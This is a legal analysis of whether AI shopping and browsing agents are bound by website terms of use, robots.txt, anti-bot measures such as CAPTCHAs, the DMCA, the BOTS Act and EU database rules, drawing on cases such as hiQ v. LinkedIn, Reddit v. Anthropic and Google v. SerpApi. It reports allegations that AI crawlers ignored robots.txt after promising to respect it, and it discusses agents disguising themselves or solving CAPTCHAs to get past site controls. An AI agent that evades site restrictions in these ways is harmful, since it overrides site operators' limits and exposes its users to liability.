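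Treating the agent as a tool suggests that the user isn't bound, since a tool can't know of the terms on her behalf. But she chose to let software tick boxes for her, and it would be odd if that choice freed her from terms that would have bound her had she ticked the boxes herself. A court would probably hold her to an online shop's ordinary terms and hesitate over surprising ones, such as a yearly subscription. American law already excludes a standard-form term if the business had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the deal had she known of it.

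The closest ruling on attribution concerns human contractors. hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, paid contractors known as "turkers" to check its data while logged in to LinkedIn. When LinkedIn caught them, they opened accounts under false names. hiQ argued that it was not responsible for independent contractors. Judge Edward Chen disagreed because hiQ had given the instructions and the turkers "acted as its agent regarding the log-in process" (Neuburger, 2022, *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*). A company that used software to open the false accounts would be unlikely to do better, because UETA treats a program's acts as those of whoever uses it.

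The developer does not become a party to a website's terms when an agent accepts them. The agent ticks the box for its user, and the user and the website operator cannot impose a contract on a developer that has not agreed to it.

### What the terms now say about agents

According to Cooley, Amazon requires AI agents to identify themselves, for instance through a user-agent string, and to stay on the public parts of its site. An agent that followed both rules could compare headphones but not look up past orders or pay from the customer's account.

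eBay goes further in the user agreement that took effect in February 2026. It prohibits robots, scrapers and other automated means of access without its permission, and it lists "buy-for-me agents" and bots driven by large language models among them, along with any process that tries to place orders without human review. An agent that fills the cart and waits for its user to press the button falls outside that last example. It is still arguably an "automated means", so a user who wants to be safe has to ask eBay.

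Pattison and colleagues also cite restrictions on automated access by LinkedIn, WhatsApp and *The New York Times*. By contrast, Anthropic's own lawyer agreed in court that Reddit's user agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping.

Clauses written before AI agents existed are harder to apply to them. A rule against "robots" was aimed at programs that fetch thousands of pages, and a customer could argue that her browser is not a robot just because it includes an assistant. Courts tend to read unclear standard terms against the business that wrote them, which is presumably why *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to ban automated agents explicitly and to obtain conspicuous consent.

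### LinkedIn's win over hiQ

The best-known American judgment enforcing a ban on automated collection came at the end of hiQ's dispute with LinkedIn. hiQ had twice won in the Ninth Circuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but in autumn 2022 Judge Chen held that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and through false accounts used by its contractors, known as turkers.

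hiQ's main defence was that the agreement contradicted itself, because it warned members that others could see, copy and use what they posted. The judge answered that such a warning does not permit copying by prohibited means. hiQ also called the agreement unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. On a literal reading, it said, every visitor broke some clause, so LinkedIn could pick its targets for anti-competitive reasons. He replied that "[n]o reasonable user would so interpret the User Agreement" (quoted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can* (2022)).

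LinkedIn still did not get final judgment on the scraping, because the judge thought a jury could find that it had given up its right to object. Some LinkedIn employees may have known about hiQ's methods as early as October 2014, and the company let staff attend hiQ's conferences, but it sent no legal demand until 2017. A shop that tolerates agents for years because they bring in sales could face the same argument.

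The parties settled before trial. In hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to destroy its scraping code and the data, and never again to access LinkedIn by automated means, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not". The court entered the judgment on December 8, 2022, according to Neuburger's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022). The amount is a poor guide to what scraping costs a site, because hiQ had been effectively insolvent since 2019, the parties had negotiated the figure, and no judge had assessed LinkedIn's loss.

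### Visitors who never log in

Judge Chen reached the opposite result in January 2024. Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools, had accounts with Facebook and Instagram but collected public information from them while logged out. Meta, which owns both sites, argued that its terms covered logged-out scraping too, because anyone who visits Facebook sends requests to its servers and so uses its physical infrastructure (Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*). The judge disagreed and found that Bright Data "did not breach the terms either while it had accounts" or after closing them (MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data*). Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month.

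The decision interprets Meta's wording, and another site could draft its terms to cover logged-out visitors expressly, but it would have to prove that those visitors knew of the terms. A link in the footer would probably not be enough to prove this against a consumer's agent that reads one product page. A developer that has received a letter quoting the terms, and whose own servers keep fetching pages, is much more like Verio.

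Whether the developer uses the site again depends on where the browser runs. Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon, so it is hard to say that Perplexity accepted Amazon's terms by visiting the site. Perplexity staff who opened Amazon accounts to test the Assistant might have accepted the terms for the company, but no reported ruling in the case deals with that.

### When copyright law displaces the contract

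A site can have a valid contract and still lose a claim for breach, because federal statutes override conflicting state law. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, a state-law claim fails if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right claimed is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. The claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

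X lost to Bright Data on a related ground in May 2024. X wanted to stop Bright Data from copying and selling public posts, which X does not own but only licenses from its users. Judge William Alsup held that allowing this would give X "its own private copyright system", at odds with the one Congress enacted. Proskauer (2024), the firm that defended Bright Data, quotes the passage. In November 2024, Alsup let X revive claims about the strain on its servers, which do not concern copying. In 2022, the appeals court in New York had held that copyright law barred Genius, a song-lyrics site, from enforcing its terms against Google for copying lyrics.

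Reddit's case against Anthropic has gone better for the site so far. Reddit sued in a San Francisco state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied Reddit users' posts to train the chatbot Claude. It claimed breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with its contracts with users, unfair competition, and trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with physical property, including servers. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court.

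She agreed that Reddit's posts are the kind of work copyright covers, but found an extra element in every claim. For the contract claim, she pointed to limits on particular "methods of access" and to rules against conduct that impairs Reddit's systems, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). Those rules can be broken without copying any posts. Part of the unfair competition claim rested on Reddit's allegation that Anthropic had publicly promised to respect robots.txt and then ignored it.

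She also wrote that "Anthropic and Reddit are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement", but the order decided only which court should hear the case, and it relied on the allegations in Reddit's complaint. It is not a ruling that a company accepts a site's terms by sending bots to it. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer described the supposed contract at the hearing as "an allegation of a bargain".

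Anthropic then raised the copyright argument again in state court, where Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, thought Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's point about users' privacy, but the judge gave no indication of how he would rule. That summer, a federal judge in New York dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims against Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that sells search-engine results, because copyright law preempted them, Mealey's (2026) reports.

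Copyright law is unlikely to displace a rule that bars shopping agents from placing orders, because that rule has nothing to do with copying. The defence that copyright law displaces a website's terms is much more useful to a developer whose agent collects articles, reviews or posts and gives its user the text.

### What one breach costs the user

Even if the shop proves that its customer agreed to the ban on agents and broke it, the damages would be small. Damages for breach of contract put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the contract had been kept, and the shop is already almost there. The customer paid full price for the headphones, and the shop made its usual profit. It lost only a tiny amount of server time and the chance to show her a few advertisements, so the first hour of a lawyer's time could cost more than the shop could hope to win.

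A site can try to set the damages for a breach in advance. Since November 2024, X's terms have charged $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses beyond a limit of one million a day, or 1.5 cents a post. An agent that reads a few hundred posts for one person never reaches that limit. Courts refuse to enforce such clauses when the sum is a penalty and not a reasonable estimate of loss, so a shop could not simply set damages of $10,000 per agent visit.

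Closing the account is faster than suing and costs almost nothing. The shop does not have to go to court, prove its loss or even show that the customer accepted the terms, since a business can generally refuse a customer as long as it does not discriminate unlawfully. The customer may lose her order history, gift-card balance and digital purchases, and someone who sells on eBay for a living could lose her income. For most people, the threat of losing an account is a stronger reason to obey the terms than the threat of a lawsuit. Pattison and colleagues report that Nikita Bier, head of product at X, threatened to ban any user who experimented with the kind of automated access offered by OpenClaw, an agent that can work through a browser where the user is already logged in.

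Bans have drawbacks for the site too. It has to detect the agent, and a mistake shuts out an innocent customer. Even a correct ban removes someone who was trying to spend money there. A shop facing thousands of such customers has good reason to pursue the one company that supplies their agents.

### Suing the toolmaker

Ticketmaster did this in 2007, when it sued RMG Technologies, whose software let brokers buy tickets on its site much faster than fans could. Eric Goldman, in his comments accompanying McCarthy's post, says the facts are still unclear. As he understands them, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many IP addresses connected with RMG, which made the requests harder to block.

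In October 2007, a federal judge in Los Angeles granted Ticketmaster a preliminary injunction against RMG. On the contract claim, she thought Ticketmaster would probably show that RMG had itself accepted the terms by using the site with notice of them. She also thought Ticketmaster was likely to win on copyright and anti-circumvention law. RMG then effectively stopped defending the case, and in 2008 the court entered a default judgment of about $18.2 million. That sum was statutory damages for circumvention, so the case is better evidence that a toolmaker can lose than that breaching terms of use is expensive.

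RMG is a worse defendant than Perplexity in several ways. It built a product around one site, for brokers who bought scarce tickets to resell, and it apparently carried their traffic. Perplexity's Comet is a general browser, and its user buys headphones that the shop is happy to sell to anyone. But RMG's customers operated a tool that did one thing, while Perplexity's servers choose each step. A court that focused mainly on who directs the purchase could find Perplexity more active than RMG.

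### Inducing customers to breach

A developer that never accepted the terms can still be liable for getting others to break them. The tort is called interference with contract. In California the site operator has to prove that:

- it had a valid contract with its customer;
- the developer knew of the contract;
- the developer acted intentionally to bring about a breach or disruption, or knew that one was substantially certain to follow;
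- the customer did break the contract, or something disrupted it;
- the site operator suffered damage as a result.

Amazon could probably prove the first two against Perplexity easily, given its repeated warnings. Intent is less certain. Perplexity would say that its customers decide where to shop and that it sells a browser for the whole web. Amazon would answer that the Assistant breaks its terms whenever it shops in a customer's account, and that Perplexity declined to send the user-agent string that would have let Amazon enforce those terms. That refusal seems the most awkward fact for Perplexity because it concerns Amazon in particular rather than browsing in general.

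Damage is again the weak point, though less so than in a suit against one shopper, because Amazon could add up the effect of every customer who uses the Assistant and what it spends on detecting them. It could also ask for an injunction, which it would probably value more than money. Amazon sued only under the two computer-access statutes. One possible reason is that an interference claim would require it to argue that its own customers had broken their contracts.

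The tort has come up in two of the scraping cases. Although Meta lost its contract claim against Bright Data, Judge Chen let it pursue a claim that Bright Data sold scraped data to companies whose own Facebook and Instagram account terms prohibited scraping. Meta then dropped the whole case. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) explains that Reddit's interference claim concerns its privacy promises to its users. Reddit accuses Anthropic of disrupting Reddit's performance of its own contracts, while a shop would accuse the developer of inducing customers to break theirs.

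A developer can also bring an interference claim against the site. hiQ accused LinkedIn of interfering with hiQ's contracts with its customers by cutting off the data. Judge Chen thought the claim promising in 2017 but ruled against hiQ in 2022, because California legally protects communications connected with litigation, and that protection covered LinkedIn's warning letter. Perplexity would face the same obstacle if it sued over Amazon's letters, but perhaps not if it sued over a technical block.

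### Terms that nobody reads

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did read only a small part of it. It seems unfair, then, to treat a ban on agents deep in a website's terms as something the customer promised. Pattison and colleagues add that platforms wrote many of these rules with malicious bots in mind, and that a person who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent.

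Site operators have a reasonable answer, at least when the other side is a company. The law has never required people to read a contract to be bound by it, only to have a fair chance to read it, because otherwise customers would be better off not reading. A developer that has received several letters from Amazon's lawyers knows what the terms forbid. Operators can also repeat LinkedIn's warning that sites without legal protection will put more pages behind passwords.

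That answer works less well against an ordinary shopper. She has received no letter, and the clause may be one of dozens in a document that the shop can change at any time. AI agents could make shoppers better informed, since software can read the terms in seconds and warn its user that the shop does not allow agents before it puts anything in the cart. A user who gets that warning and tells the agent to go ahead can no longer say that she didn't know. Developers therefore have a commercial reason not to build the warning, and few shops could show that a customer had seen it.

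## Must an agent obey robots.txt and anti-bot measures?

Besides setting terms of use, a site operator can deal with unwanted software by posting instructions for programs to follow or by putting up a technical barrier. American law gives the instructions almost no force of their own. Getting past a barrier is riskier, because it can violate copyright law's ban on defeating digital locks or, on a ticket site, a 2016 statute against ticket bots.

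### How robots.txt works

A site operator puts robots.txt, a plain text file, at a fixed address on its server. Suppose the headphone shop wants to keep GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training data for OpenAI, away from its customers' reviews. Three lines are enough:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /reviews/
Allow: /
```

The first line names GPTBot, the second bars it from the reviews folder, and the third allows it on the whole site. Both rules match a page in the reviews folder, but the longer one takes priority, so GPTBot should not visit that page. Other crawlers may visit any page, because the file doesn't mention them. With an asterisk in place of the name, the rules would apply to every crawler without rules of its own.

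Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, devised robots.txt in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022 as RFC 9309. Compliance is voluntary. Under the standard, crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The server doesn't check whether a crawler has read the file, and a crawler that ignores it gets the same pages.

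### Is an agent a crawler or a browser?

OpenAI uses a separate user-agent string, ChatGPT-User, when it fetches a page at a user's request. It tells site operators that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits, since a person started them. Google says much the same about its own tools that fetch pages at a user's request. Anthropic says its bots, including Claude-User, which fetches pages to answer users' questions, respect robots.txt and won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs.

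Koster's original guidance gives OpenAI's position some historical support. It excluded ordinary browsers from the definition of a robot because a human operates them, and browsers don't check robots.txt before opening a link. If a user tells her agent to open one shop's returns policy, the agent does what her browser would have done.

Site operators can answer that the user may never look at the page her agent opens, or at the ads that pay for it. Often she hasn't chosen the page either. If she asks for the best headphones under $150, her agent may open 60 pages at a dozen shops she has never heard of. When one developer's servers handle thousands of such requests a day, the resulting traffic looks to the shops much like a crawl.

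RFC 9309 doesn't settle whether robots.txt applies to an agent driving a browser, because it describes a browser as a client that displays web pages and crawlers as automated clients, and such an agent is both. Treating the agent as a browser seems right when the user names the page, but less so as the agent chooses more of the pages itself. In practice, local agents usually send an ordinary browser's user-agent string, as Comet does, so a rule that names an AI company's bot doesn't match them.

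### Does ignoring robots.txt break the law?

The clearest American ruling came in December 2025, in a lawsuit by Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable. Ziff Davis had used robots.txt to tell GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to stay off its sites, and it sued OpenAI for copying its articles anyway. Among other things, it argued that OpenAI had circumvented a technical protection for copyrighted works. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, quotes Judge Sidney Stein's reasons for dismissing that claim. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. He reasoned that a crawler needs no password or special process to get past the file, and that disregarding a request isn't circumvention.

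Ziff Davis tried again, alleging that OpenAI had encouraged publishers to rely on robots.txt, that its staff then found compliance was getting in the way of their work, and that the company reconfigured GPTBot to ignore the files. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused to allow the new claim. He reasoned that even if the allegations were true, robots.txt works only when a bot's creator chooses to obey it, and the creator's bad faith doesn't make the file an access control. Other parts of the case, including copyright claims, continued into 2026.

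The decision concerned copyright law, but it may matter in other areas of law. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that it casts a little doubt on treating robots.txt as a "gate" under *Van Buren*, and predicts that scrapers will cite it. That is consistent with *hiQ*, where even a letter and technical blocks did not put public pages off limits.

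A robots.txt file may still be useful as evidence that a developer knew a site didn't want its bot, particularly if the site's terms repeat the rule. A developer that promises to obey the file and then doesn't may also be liable for breaking that promise, as Reddit alleges against Anthropic. OpenAI's cautious wording avoids making that promise for visits started by users.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

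Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which Ziff Davis relied on, is a better fit for CAPTCHAs and similar barriers. Congress wrote it mainly to stop people from cracking the encryption on films, music and software. It makes three things unlawful:

- circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work;
- supplying tools or services for doing so, if the supplier designed them mainly for that purpose, markets them for it, or offers something with little other commercial use;
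- supplying tools of the same kind that defeat protections against copying, as opposed to access.

A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires visitors to supply information or complete a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing it means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without that authority. A successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. In the Ninth Circuit, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone infringed its copyright, but some other courts require a link between the circumvention and infringement.

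#### Google v. SerpApi

SerpApi, a Texas company, runs automated Google searches and sells the results. Google tries to stop this with SearchGuard, an anti-bot measure it launched in January 2025. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains that SearchGuard sends a short program to browsers it doesn't recognise. A person's browser runs the program unnoticed and returns details about itself, while software that sends searches in bulk usually fails this test. According to Google, SerpApi disguised its searches as human ones, solved the test once and shared the resulting pass with machines that had never taken it.

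Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in northern California dismissed Google's suit on July 20, 2026. The DMCA protects only copyrighted works, and Google had described its results as public information that it gathers and arranges. Google didn't claim copyright in that arrangement, so the judge permanently dismissed its claim for pages with no copyrighted content.

Some results pages also have a Knowledge Panel, a box that may show a photograph Google licenses from someone else. For those photographs, Google had to show that SearchGuard operated with the owner's authority. Google argued that its licences implied this, but it hadn't told the court what they contained. The judge let Google try again on this part of its claim.

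SerpApi lost on most of its other arguments. The judge held that anyone injured by a violation can sue, that disguising automated searches can be circumvention, and that a company can break the rule on circumvention tools without selling any.

In August Google refiled, naming four sources of authority: its agreement with Reddit, agreements with two unnamed companies, and its own privacy policy. SerpApi (2026) replied in its motion to dismiss that Google hadn't quoted any of the agreements, and that a duty to protect content from "unauthorized third-party access", for example, could mean only keeping hackers out of Google's internal servers. SerpApi also pointed out that one of Google's two sample photographs, a 1921 picture of the baseball player Babe Ruth, was in the public domain.

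The judge dismissed Google's case against SerpApi again on November 9, rejecting all four sources and calling the allegations about one unnamed partner "bare and conclusory" (Novaknown, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*, 2026). She gave Google until November 30 to file a third version of its complaint, or the case would end for good. Schwartz stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

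The size of the possible award is one reason for caution about Google's theory. SerpApi multiplied the $200 minimum by Google's count of its searches and got $7.06 trillion. A court probably wouldn't award that much, but the figure shows that a penalty meant for cracking DVDs is a bad fit for software that opens millions of web pages.

#### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Eleven days after the first Google ruling, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan allowed most of a similar case about the same anti-bot measure, SearchGuard, to go ahead. Reddit licenses its posts to Google, which shows extracts in search results. Reddit alleges that SerpApi got past SearchGuard to collect those extracts and that Perplexity used SerpApi's service to feed its AI answer engine.

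Engelmayer rejected SerpApi's argument that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human can read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a home's door only for residents. He thought extracts several sentences long could plausibly be original enough for copyright. He didn't require each copyright owner to have approved SearchGuard specifically. It was enough that Reddit's users had granted rights to Reddit, and that Reddit's agreement with Google restricted use of the content and required protection against unauthorized access.

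The ruling on Perplexity matters most for agents because Engelmayer held that a company that uses a circumvention service can itself be circumventing. Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the searches itself, so Perplexity couldn't put all the blame on its supplier. He dismissed the claim under the rule on copying because SearchGuard doesn't control what anyone does with a page after reaching it.

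#### How far do the judges disagree?

The two judges agree on more than the outcomes suggest. Both accepted that disguising a bot can be circumvention and that a plaintiff need not own the copyright. Engelmayer also had no reason to consider results pages without copyrighted content, because Reddit sued only over its posts.

The disagreement is about authority. Engelmayer distinguished Google's first complaint because it did not describe the terms of Google's licences. Google then built much of its new complaint on Reddit's position, alleging that Reddit had specifically asked it to use technical measures against scrapers (PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms*). Gonzalez Rogers still wasn't satisfied. Both judges ruled only on whether the allegations were sufficient for the cases to proceed, and neither decision binds other courts. The practical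 lesson for site operators is to write permission to use such measures into their licences, as internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* suggests.

#### Would a shopping agent be breaking a lock?

If the headphone shop wrote its own product descriptions and took its own photographs, it has one advantage over Google, because every product page contains copyrighted work and the shop doesn't have to prove that anyone else gave permission. Many shops use the manufacturer's photographs, though, and those could raise the same difficulty that defeated Google's claim. A checkout page that shows only a name, a price and a button may contain nothing that copyright protects.

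Whether an agent circumvents an anti-bot measure also depends on how it gets past it. Comet is a real browser on the user's own computer, so it may pass a test like SearchGuard without disguising anything. If the shop shows a CAPTCHA and the agent asks its user to solve it, the user has done what the shop wanted. An agent that solves the CAPTCHA itself is much closer to circumvention, because the test is meant to let only humans through. In Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, the judge treated a CAPTCHA as a measure that controls access.

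If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer conducts the visit and so looks like Perplexity in Reddit's case. If it runs on the user's device, a court that followed the reasoning in Amazon's case might find that the user circumvented the measures. The user could then owe at least $200, though a court can reduce or cancel the award if the user had no reason to know that they were breaking the law. The developer of a general-purpose browser would probably not be liable for supplying it, because browsers have many other uses. A company that advertised its agent as good at beating CAPTCHAs would have a much weaker defence.

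Outside the Ninth Circuit, a shop may also have to show that the circumvention is connected to copyright infringement. That will be hard if the agent only read a price and bought the headphones.

### When visits become a burden on the server

Since the 1990s, courts have let site operators sue for trespass to chattels over interference with their servers. Reddit brought this claim, among others, against Anthropic. The claim doesn't depend on copyright or a contract, but harm is difficult to prove.

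In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge, which let people compare auctions on different sites, sent robots to eBay about 100,000 times a day. eBay objected and blocked many of the company's IP addresses. It estimated that the robots made up to 1.53% of the requests its site received. Judge Ronald Whyte granted a preliminary injunction. The load was small, but he reasoned that if Bidder's Edge could continue, others would copy it, and together they could slow the site or crash it.

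California's Supreme Court set a stricter test for trespass in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six waves of emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees, and continued after Intel asked him to stop. The court held, by four votes to three, that this wasn't trespass, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked, and didn't threaten to. Annoyance at the contents and lost staff time didn't count. The majority interpreted the eBay decision as based on threatened harm to the system itself.

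#### How much load does one agent add?

If the headphone shop serves one million pages a day, an agent that opens 40 pages before buying accounts for 0.004% of that day's traffic. It would take 375 such purchases a day to match Bidder's Edge's 1.5% share, and some of those customers would otherwise have opened many of the pages themselves.

Even 1.5% would do this shop no harm. A million pages a day averages about 12 a second, and the shop could serve 38 more each second. If visits were spread evenly, that would be enough for another 83,000 agents a day at 40 pages each. But if the shop put a limited-edition pair on sale at noon and every agent opened a page every five seconds, about 190 agents at once would use up the spare capacity and slow the site down for everyone.

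Under *Hamidi* a shop would struggle to sue any one of the 190 users, because each sent only one request every five seconds and did not harm the server alone. It has a better claim against a developer whose own servers sent all the requests, especially after a warning. If the agents run locally, the requests come from the users' machines, so the shop would have to argue that the developer caused the combined load by the way it built the agent. That argument seems reasonable if the agent ignores error messages and keeps retrying, since a developer can easily prevent this.

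The numbers are larger for companies that collect data. Reddit (2025) alleged in its complaint that SerpApi and two other firms opened almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks. That is over 200 million a day, or about 1.6% of the 13.7 billion searches Google handles daily, close to the Bidder's Edge share. Google alleges that answering SerpApi's searches costs it money, but it hasn't based its suit on trespass. Bots can do much more harm to a smaller site. Even Tori Noble of EFF, who opposes new restrictions on bots, accepts in a post on Techdirt that AI bots have slowed some sites and taken others offline.

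### Ticket sites and the BOTS Act

For event tickets, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it unlawful to circumvent a security measure, access control or other technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchasing limits or "to maintain the integrity of posted online ticket purchasing order rules". It also bans anyone who took part in the circumvention, could control it, or knew or should have known about it from selling tickets obtained that way. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce it, and ticket companies and fans cannot sue under it. Civil penalties can exceed $53,000 per violation.

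The FTC brought no case until January 2021, when it settled with three New York ticket brokers. They agreed to judgments totaling about $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. Enforcement picked up after a presidential order in March 2025. That August the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it and its affiliates had bought 379,776 tickets in about 14 months through thousands of Ticketmaster accounts. They allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six per buyer.

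The broker said it didn't use bots. The FTC answered that the Act bans getting around the controls by any means, and the text supports that reading, since the prohibition itself doesn't mention bots. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states also sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, alleging among other things that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits and then resold the tickets.

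The Act prohibits circumvention, so software doesn't break it just by buying a ticket. An agent that logs in to a fan's account, waits its turn in the online queue and buys one ticket within the limit has circumvented nothing. Opening twenty places in the queue to improve the fan's chances would be different, because the queue exists to keep buyers in order.

It is hard to say whether the Act bars an agent from solving a CAPTCHA to buy a single ticket. The Act sets no minimum number of tickets, and a person can break the first ban without reselling anything. If a ticket seller uses a CAPTCHA to protect its queue, an agent that solves it to buy one seat arguably falls within the Act's wording. The fan using the agent could reply that she neither exceeded a limit nor jumped ahead of anyone, so the order rules were intact. Regulators are very unlikely to pursue her, but they might well pursue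 a developer that sold thousands of fans an agent that beats ticket sites' controls. The Act would not apply to the same agent buying limited-edition headphones.

### Can an agent prove who it is?

Many of these disputes arise because site operators can't tell a welcome agent from a hostile one. A user-agent string doesn't help, since anyone can copy it. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a more reliable method based on cryptographic signatures.

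The developer creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Its agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers details such as the site's name and an expiry time, so a copied signature soon expires and doesn't work on other sites. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the developer's private key. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests this way since 2025, and the web-security company Cloudflare checks such signatures for its customers.

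A signature identifies the developer but doesn't show that the user authorised the purchase. Showing that would take a separate credential, like the ones South and colleagues propose. Signatures are harder to use with local agents, because a private key included in every copy of a browser wouldn't stay private for long. The developer could sign each request on its own servers instead, but that would involve it more in every visit, which a developer relying on the Amazon decision may not want.

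No federal statute requires an agent to sign its requests or otherwise identify itself to a server. A site can require this by contract, as Amazon's terms do in a looser form, or block unsigned software. If a site blocks unsigned software, forging a signature to reach copyrighted pages could violate the DMCA. Unlike robots.txt, a signature check requires a visitor to supply information to get in, so the developer would have trouble arguing that it had only ignored a request.

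Noble objects to this part of the project. She supports protecting sites from bots that overload them, but argues that reliable identification would also let sites block competitors, critics and anyone who hasn't paid, and could shut out archivists, researchers and accessibility tools. Her concern is well founded for public pages, where a site could replace open access with a list of approved companies. It is weaker when an agent spends money from a customer's account, because the shop has an ordinary reason to know whose software is placing the order. Developers also have little incentive to sign while the main result may be that sites can block them more easily.

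## How do Europe, the UK and China regulate automated access?

American courts look at who enters a computer and whether the site operator has withdrawn permission. In the EU, the basic hacking offence depends largely on whether someone broke through a security measure, and in the UK on whether they knew the access was unauthorised. Chinese courts have so far treated agents mainly as a problem of unfair competition between companies. A user's consent therefore protects an agent's developer more in some places than in others.

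### The EU's hacking offence

Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise intentional access to an information system "without right", at least where the offender gains access "by infringing a security measure" and the case is not minor. Access is without right if neither the owner nor another right holder has authorised it, or if national law does not permit it. Each state writes its own offence and may go further than the directive requires.

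An agent that reads the headphone shop's public pages infringes no security measure. A remote agent that signs in with its user's password is a harder case. The shop can argue that the password is meant to admit only that customer, so anyone else who uses it infringes the measure. The developer can answer that the customer chose to let the agent in. The developer has the better argument if the shop bans agents only in its terms of service, because recital 17 of the directive rules out criminal liability where a breach of such terms is the only reason for calling the access unauthorised.

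A letter from the shop makes it easier to prove that the developer knowingly acted without right, but a prosecutor would still need to prove that the developer infringed a security measure. If the shop blocked the developer's IP addresses and the developer switched to new ones, as Power Ventures did, the block might qualify as a security measure. In that case, though, the Ninth Circuit gave more weight to the letter than to the block.

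French law is stricter because its offence covers anyone who fraudulently enters or remains in a data-processing system, even if they broke no security measure. In 2015 France's highest court upheld the conviction of Olivier Laurelli, a blogger who had reached a health agency's internal documents through a Google search because of a security fault. He had stayed in the system and copied files after noticing that it was meant to require a login. A developer that keeps entering customers' accounts after a warning letter would run a greater risk in France.

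### Database rights and Ryanair's terms

Site operators in the EU also have a property right that American ones lack. Under the 1996 Database Directive, anyone who invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting or re-using a substantial part of them for 15 years. Repeated extraction of small parts can also infringe the right if it conflicts with the normal use of the database. Investment in creating the data does not count, so a shop gets no database right just by setting its own prices.

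One agent that opens 40 product pages takes very little of a shop's database, but a developer that serves thousands of users may be re-using a substantial part of it. In *Innoweb v. Wegener* (2013), Innoweb's search engine passed each user's query about used cars to several advertising sites in real time, and made about 100,000 searches a day on Wegener's site. Each user saw only a few results, but the EU Court of Justice held that Innoweb was re-using a substantial part of Wegener's database because it gave the public another way to search all of it. An agent that queries the same few sites for everyone looks rather similar. In *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), the court added that the database's maker must show a risk to its chance of recovering its investment, which would be hard if the agent's users go on to buy from the shop.

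Where no database right exists, a site operator can use a contract to restrict automated collection. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that collected Ryanair's fares automatically, let consumers compare them and took a commission on bookings. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited automated collection for commercial purposes. PR Aviation relied on the Database Directive, which lets lawful users extract small parts of a protected database and invalidates contract terms that say otherwise. But the Dutch courts had found that Ryanair's data did not qualify for protection. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the directive's limits on contracts therefore did not apply, so Ryanair could restrict use by contract, subject to national law.

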